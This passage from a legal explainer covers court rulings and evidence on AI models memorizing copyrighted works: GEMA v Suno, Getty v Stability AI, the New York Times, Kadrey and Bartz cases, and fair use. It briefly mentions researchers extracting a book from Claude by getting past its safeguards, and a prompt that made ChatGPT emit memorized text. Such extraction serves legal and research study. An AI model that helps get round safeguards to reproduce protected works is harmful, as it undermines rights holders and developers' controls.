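Suno also argued that its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court answered that GEMA's claim concerned only six songs, and that models are more likely to retain works that occur often in the training data. The court also said the copy did not have to be exact. Audio models discard fine detail by design, and an MP3 file also keeps only what people can hear. The court answered the objection that no single place in the model holds the song by comparing the weights to a progressively stored JPEG, which scatters a picture's information through the file.

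The court held that the text and data mining exception did not protect Suno. As in the OpenAI case, the exception did not cover works retained in the weights. Suno had also bypassed a technical barrier to downloading from YouTube, so it lacked the lawful access that the exception requires. The court added that if developers cannot prevent memorization with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all, a reading that would affect many other companies.

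Because the training took place in the United States, the court applied US law to it and rejected Suno's fair use defence. The court distinguished two US decisions, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, because the works in those cases had not reappeared in the outputs. It left open whether the weights are copies under US law. When Conventus Law described the judgment, it was not final and Suno could appeal.

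### What 176 attempts can show

The court held that repeating a prompt does not steer the model, because the prompt, the weights and the resulting probabilities stay the same. This is correct, and a song that appears only once in 176 attempts may still be stored in the model.

But repeated attempts make a chance match more likely. Suppose a model that had never encountered a song would produce a recognizably similar melody with probability $q$ on each attempt. If $q$ is one in a million, the chance of at least one match in 176 attempts is about 0.02%, and a match is strong evidence of memorization. If $q$ is one in a thousand, the chance is about 16%, and a single match is weak evidence. Popular songs share many chord sequences and melodic shapes, so $q$ is harder to estimate for a tune than for 50 tokens of prose. A suitable negative control would repeat the 176 attempts with songs released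 after the model was trained.

The court ruled out chance without an expert opinion. It held that one matching output per work was enough, noting that Suno had not addressed the research in evidence or offered another explanation. The court's note-by-note comparison supports the finding if the matches were long and detailed. For a song that took 176 attempts to match, a control would have made the evidence much stronger.

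The number of attempts also affected whether Suno had given the public access to the songs. One form of this claim failed because it requires that people can get a work at a time they choose, and a user might need up to 176 attempts. GEMA succeeded under a broader right of communication to the public, which covers offering a model that holds works ready for retrieval. The court noted that Suno's site had 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024, so some of the public would receive a match even if only one attempt in 176 produced it. But that figure does not show how many people entered the lyrics of these six songs, so it is better evidence of a potential audience than of actual copying.

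Suno's direct liability depended on its model having memorized the works and on the works appearing in response to open-ended prompts. If a song appeared only after prompts that steered the model toward it, a court would have to assess the provider's liability under the rules for intermediaries. Future defendants therefore have a strong reason to examine the claimant's exact prompts.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

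A week before the OpenAI ruling, on November 4, 2025, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claims about training and outputs. Its remaining copyright claim was that Stability AI had brought an infringing copy into the United Kingdom by making the model available there.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an infringing copy. But she held that a model must have contained a copy at some point to be one, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. In her view, the weights were the product of patterns learned in training.

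The Munich rulings and the Getty ruling addressed very different cases, although their descriptions of what weights contain are hard to reconcile. GEMA produced outputs that matched particular songs and argued that the songs were in the model. Getty did not show that the model had memorized any of its photographs. It argued that the model was an infringing copy because its creation had involved copying, whether or not the weights still held the pictures. Getty did produce images with its watermark, using prompts that, as Haviv and colleagues note, followed the wording of real Getty captions, but those images are evidence about its trade mark rather than about any one photograph.

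The High Court therefore did not decide what would happen if a claimant proved that Stable Diffusion had memorized a specific picture. The owner of one of the photographs that researchers extracted from version 1.4 would have a much better case than Getty had. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

### The opinion in Like Company v Google

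The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice may not settle whether a trained model is a copy of the works it memorized. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini's use of news articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (November 3, 2026), Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, treats the questions about training as hypothetical and inadmissible because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles.

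Szpunar discusses those questions anyway, and considers "the trained model in itself" when he examines whether training involves acts of reproduction. He warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional. His opinion does not bind the judges, and if they agree that the training questions are inadmissible, they can decide the case without ruling on whether a model is a copy.

He also concludes that the text and data mining exception generally covers training unless publishers opt out, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *EuGH-Gutachten* that developers need lawful access and may not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites. The Munich court also accepts that the exception can apply to training, but it objects to the works that remain in the weights afterwards.

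### The United States and remedies

In the version of its AI training report released in May 2025, the US Copyright Office said that copying a model's weights may engage the reproduction right, depending on whether the model has memorized substantial protected expression from the work. The Office sees a strong argument that copying the weights engages that right where the model can output a close copy that the prompt did not supply. The report does not bind courts. When Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026, no US court had decided whether a model is a copy of works it has memorized. Courts in *Andersen v. Stability AI* and *Kadrey* had rejected the broader claim that a model is an infringing derivative work simply because of what it trained on.

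Whether a model is itself a copy affects who is liable. When film studios sued Sony over its video recorders, the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for copies its customers made, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that this rule does not help a developer whose model is itself an infringing copy, because the developer made that copy. The same reasoning would apply to anyone who copies the model.

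Whether a model is a copy also affects what a court can order. US law allows courts to impound and destroy infringing copies, and the *New York Times* asked for the destruction of OpenAI's GPT models. The same provision covers moulds, master tapes, film negatives and other articles used to make infringing copies. One could argue from this list that a model is a tool for making copies and not a copy, but Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a film negative is plainly both. The distinction would help a developer little at this stage, since the court could impound the model either way.

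Destroying a model is a drastic remedy when it has memorized a few works and learned general patterns from millions of others. But nobody can delete one song from the weights as they would delete a file, because the same weights contribute to many different outputs. A developer can retrain the model without the song, which may be very expensive, or add a filter, which leaves the copy in the model. US courts have discretion over whether to order destruction or an injunction, and Cooper and Grimmelmann expect the frequency of regurgitation to affect that decision and the size of any damages.

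The Munich court prohibited Suno from infringing the six compositions, ordered it to disclose the scale of its use and found it liable for damages. It left the question of whether the injunction also covers models newer than versions 3.5 and 4 to enforcement proceedings. If the injunction does not cover them automatically, GEMA may have to repeat its tests on each new model.

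## How memorization evidence has been used in United States lawsuits

Lemley and Cooper count more than 100 pending lawsuits over generative AI, most of which challenge developers' copying during training. In these cases memorization is usually indirect evidence. Plaintiffs cite it to show that a developer trained on their works, or to argue that training was not fair use because the model reproduces the works for users.

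### Published studies

Both sides have cited the experiments that Carlini and other researchers ran on language and image models. In one filing, the defence divided 109 images by 175 million generations and concluded that researchers had "largely failed" to extract expressive material. Carlini rejects this calculation. Getty Images cited the same study to show that Stable Diffusion sometimes regenerates training images. Carlini agrees that it does, but doubts that this helps Getty much, because the team found no Getty photographs among the copies.

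In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers sued over Copilot, a tool that suggests computer code. They argued that Copilot was increasingly likely to output their code verbatim, and cited a study's finding that bigger models memorize more. In 2024 the judge found this unpersuasive because the study did not concern the plaintiffs' code or focus on Copilot. The researchers had also written that Copilot rarely produced memorized code unless someone entered a long excerpt very similar to the training data. The plaintiffs had already tried and failed to make Copilot produce an identical copy of their code. Carlini agrees with the judge's reading.

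Artists used the image study with more success that year in *Andersen v. Stability AI*. DeviantArt, one of the defendants, argued that the study had found so few copies, 109 from the 350,000 most-duplicated images, that it was implausible the model could reproduce the plaintiffs' art. The judge refused to dismiss the claim on that basis. He noted that the study was only one of the allegations that made the claim plausible, and that the artists disputed what its sample showed.

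The two rulings are compatible. Both judges were deciding whether a claim was plausible enough to proceed, but the artists had other allegations about how the models work, while the programmers needed the study to make up for their own failed tests. A study of other people's pictures would help the artists much less once they have to prove their case. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) listed *Andersen* among the cases in which the firm expected decisive motions that year.

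Research on commercial chatbots has a similar limit. Carlini and other researchers found a prompt that made ChatGPT output memorized text, but almost all of it was boilerplate that appears on many websites. The result is good evidence that a developer's safety training does not remove memorized text from the model, but it reveals little about novels or journalism, and Carlini advises lawyers to collect their own evidence.

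### Plaintiffs' own prompts

When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it attached to its complaint 100 examples of GPT-4 output that closely matched its articles. It had obtained them by entering the start of an article and letting the model continue, much as researchers do. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts, often by including long excerpts, and had needed tens of thousands of attempts. The *Times* said it had used only the first few words or sentences of each article.

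OpenAI's objection does little to rebut the claim that its model memorized articles. If an output matches an article for hundreds of words beyond the prompt, neither the prompt nor chance can explain the match, even over tens of thousands of attempts. The objection is stronger against the claim that ChatGPT replaces the newspaper, because few readers would make that many attempts to read an old article.

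Judge Sidney Stein, who hears the *Times* case in Manhattan together with similar suits by authors and other publishers, ruled on motions to dismiss in April and October 2025. In April he let the news publishers' claims over outputs proceed but held that a summary does not infringe if it shares only facts and ideas with an article. In October he refused to dismiss the authors' claim over ChatGPT's summaries of their books and its outlines for sequels. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), OpenAI had argued that the authors attached no examples and that the summaries resembled the summaries of news articles. But a novel's plot and characters can be protected expression, so a summary might infringe without repeating a sentence. Such a summary is weak evidence of memorization, since a model can learn a plot from reviews.

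In October 2023 Universal, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic over the lyrics to about 500 songs. They alleged that Claude supplied lyrics on request, and that when asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly it produced much of Don McLean's "American Pie". The Buddy Holly prompt names neither the song nor its writer, so it is better evidence of copying that the user did not ask for than a request for the lyrics.

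Anthropic agreed to keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics while the case continued. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee declined to bar Anthropic from training on the songs, because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm. She also dismissed their claims that Anthropic was liable for its users' infringement, because the publishers had not identified infringement by actual users. In October 2025 she allowed a revised version of those claims to proceed.

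### What ordinary users receive

Prompts written by a plaintiff do not show what other people get from a chatbot, so the plaintiffs suing OpenAI asked for its records of user conversations. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected, but Law360 reported in January 2026 that a federal judge had ordered it to hand them over.

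OpenAI's expert searched these 20 million conversations for the news plaintiffs' articles and found 24 verbatim matches, or 0.00012% of conversations, according to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The news plaintiffs' experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. For the author plaintiffs' books, OpenAI (2026) reports 14 exact or near-exact matches in the same conversations, while the author plaintiffs found 31 in a sample of 108 million. Twelve of the 14 passages had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. Some of the short passages could be common quotations or chance matches.

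The opposing experts closely agreed, which is good evidence that regurgitation was rare in the conversations they searched. But most ChatGPT users are not asking about these works, so their rates do not measure how often a user who wants a particular article receives it. A low rate can also produce many copies on a popular service. At 24 matches per 20 million conversations, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200.

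The plaintiffs also dispute whether the records are complete. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the news organizations accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and asked the court to penalize it. The allegations include that OpenAI deleted conversations and concealed tools that could search for the plaintiffs' content. A finding that OpenAI deleted relevant conversations would make the low rates less reliable. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the news plaintiffs are holding back their output claims against OpenAI until the judge rules on the sanctions request.

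When ChatGPT's answer matches a published text, the match may come from a web page it has just retrieved rather than from memorization. An expert who wants to measure memorization therefore has to exclude answers that used web search. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief supporting neither side. The foundation thinks training was likely fair use but reproducing retrieved pages in answers likely is not, according to the report.

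### Expert tests in Kadrey and Bartz

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Their experts could not make Llama output more than 50 words from any of the books. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded in June 2025 that nobody could use Llama to "read or otherwise meaningfully access" the books. This helped Meta on fair use, because an output of 50 words does not replace a book.

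The later finding that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter book does not contradict Chhabria, because that book was not in the case. The model reproduced very little of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff.

*We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, who was also a plaintiff, is a harder case for Meta because Cooper and colleagues later found that the model had memorized nearly a third of the book. However, some of that text may be practically impossible to extract, and they tested only 50 tokens at a time. Their result suggests that the weights contain more than the 50-word limit indicates, but it does not show that a user could extract a long passage.

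In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, also decided in June 2025, Judge William Alsup assumed, as the authors contended, that Anthropic's models retained compressed copies of their books, and he did not have to decide how much the models had memorized. He still held that training was fair use, partly because the authors did not allege that Claude had given infringing text to users. Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and the public. Alsup added that the case would be different if the outputs had infringed.

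In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup assumed extensive memorization and still found training fair, so the ruling is not evidence of whether Claude memorized the plaintiffs' books. Researchers later extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which bears on a different part of the ruling, the effectiveness of the filter. But they had to get past the model's safeguards, and the book was not one of the plaintiffs'. Alsup held separately that building a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, and Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion.

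### Expert tests of OpenAI's models

When the *Times* sued, regurgitated articles were some of the best available evidence that OpenAI had trained on its journalism. Memorization is less important for that purpose now that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, lets the *Times* compare its articles directly with the defendants' datasets. The *Times* seeks judgment only on articles for which at least 80% of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. For the purposes of its motion, OpenAI does not dispute that it trained on at least one of the plaintiff authors' books.

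The experts' extraction tests now mainly concern what the models can output. OpenAI's expert entered prompts about 710 randomly chosen news articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. He also used over 9,400 prompts designed to extract text from 19 works and obtained an average of 2.3% of each. Experts for the *Times*, the *Daily News* group and the publisher Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, including some on models the public cannot use. According to OpenAI, they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of those plaintiffs' works, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each.

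These percentages may make the results look smaller than they are. The *Times* alone bases its claims on 6,030,928 articles, and 2.6% of that number would be about 157,000. An average can also obscure the fact that a model reproduced a few articles almost in full, as happened with *1984* when results were averaged across books.

In the authors' case against OpenAI, the plaintiffs' expert entered more than 5.3 million prompts, most of which gave the model a passage from a book and told it to continue. OpenAI reports that about 28,000 of the attempts (0.53%) produced matching text. Only three excerpts exceeded 300 words, all from George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. The longest was 1,899 words, about 0.6% of the novel.

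A continuous match of 1,899 words is far too long to be a coincidence, so a model had memorized that passage. OpenAI points out that the passage is in Amazon's free sample of the book, which may explain why the model memorized it. Because readers can already get the passage for free, the output is also less likely to cost Martin a sale.

OpenAI describes four kinds of safeguard: removing duplicates from the training data, adjusting the training process, teaching models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and filtering outputs. The filter compares outputs with sequences that OpenAI had identified in its own tests as more prone to regurgitation. The filter is evidence both that OpenAI tries to prevent copying and that its models had memorized text it wanted to block.

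### Memorization and the fair use factors

The first fair use factor is the purpose of the use, including whether the use is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose or adds something new. OpenAI argues that it trains models to generate new text and that rare regurgitation does not change this purpose. The plaintiff authors argue that training encodes their expression in the weights. Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) quotes an OpenAI presentation in which the company wrote that the training objective made its "models want to regurgitate" their training text.

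The quotation is good evidence of how training works, since training rewards a model for predicting the exact next word. It is weaker evidence of OpenAI's purpose, for the reason Carlini gave about diffusion models. Matthew Sag, a law professor who supports OpenAI's fair use defence, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that courts should judge transformativeness by outputs under realistic conditions. On that view, the conversation records matter much more than 250 million expert prompts.

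Memorization has little bearing on the second fair use factor, the nature of the work. The third factor is the amount used. Developers usually train on whole works, but in *Authors Guild v. Google*, a 2015 decision on Google's book search, the Second Circuit looked mainly at how much of a book Google made accessible to the public. Under this approach, memorized text matters little if a filter reliably blocks it. This argument is harder to make for open-weight models, because anyone can run them without the filter.

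The fourth factor is harm to the market for the work. In the Google case, the plaintiffs' experts had pieced together up to 16% of a book from search excerpts. The court still found that the excerpts were not a competing substitute for the book, partly because buying it would cost less than the labour of collecting them. OpenAI compares that 16% with the 4.4% average from the news articles. The comparison is imperfect, because Google showed only a few lines at a time, while an OpenAI model produced a continuous passage of 1,899 words. But if it takes millions of prompts to get 0.6% of a novel, hardly anyone will use the model instead of buying the book.

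Extraction is sometimes cheaper. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about three-quarters of the first Harry Potter book for less than most new books cost, although models memorize few books this heavily. If a plaintiff got a similar result for their own book from the public chatbot with simple prompts, they would have much stronger evidence of substitution than any in *Kadrey*.

Some arguments about market harm do not depend on memorization. Chhabria suggested in *Kadrey* that AI-generated works could flood the market and reduce sales of human-written ones, even if they copy no sentences. Meta won because the authors had presented little evidence of this harm. The authors suing OpenAI now support the argument with sales data. OpenAI replies that copyright does not protect against competition from new, non-infringing works.

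The US government supports OpenAI's position that AI training is fair use. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explains that the government wants courts to judge internal training separately from public outputs. If Judge Stein agrees, an article reproduced by a model could support a claim about that output without making the training unlawful.

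### Thomson Reuters v. Ross and the pending decision

A developer can also lose on fair use when its product does not reproduce the plaintiff's text. Ross Intelligence trained a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database. The tool answered questions with judicial opinions, not headnotes. In 2025 a district court found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes, as Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* reports. The court rejected Ross's fair use defense mainly because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

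The Third Circuit ruled against Ross on September 29, 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed this was not a generative AI case. OpenAI argues that its training is different, and Third Circuit rulings do not bind a court in New York. Still, *Ross* weakens any argument that training must be fair because a model rarely regurgitates. It helps plaintiffs less in showing how much regurgitation would make training unfair.

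OpenAI, Microsoft, the authors and the news publishers all asked Stein in September 2026 to decide central issues without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that he accepted 56 briefs from outside parties on November 6. His decision will be the first on AI training and fair use in the Second Circuit, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims. By November 24 the parties in the authors' case had filed their final briefs, and *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (Authors Guild, 2026) reported that the court had not yet scheduled a hearing.
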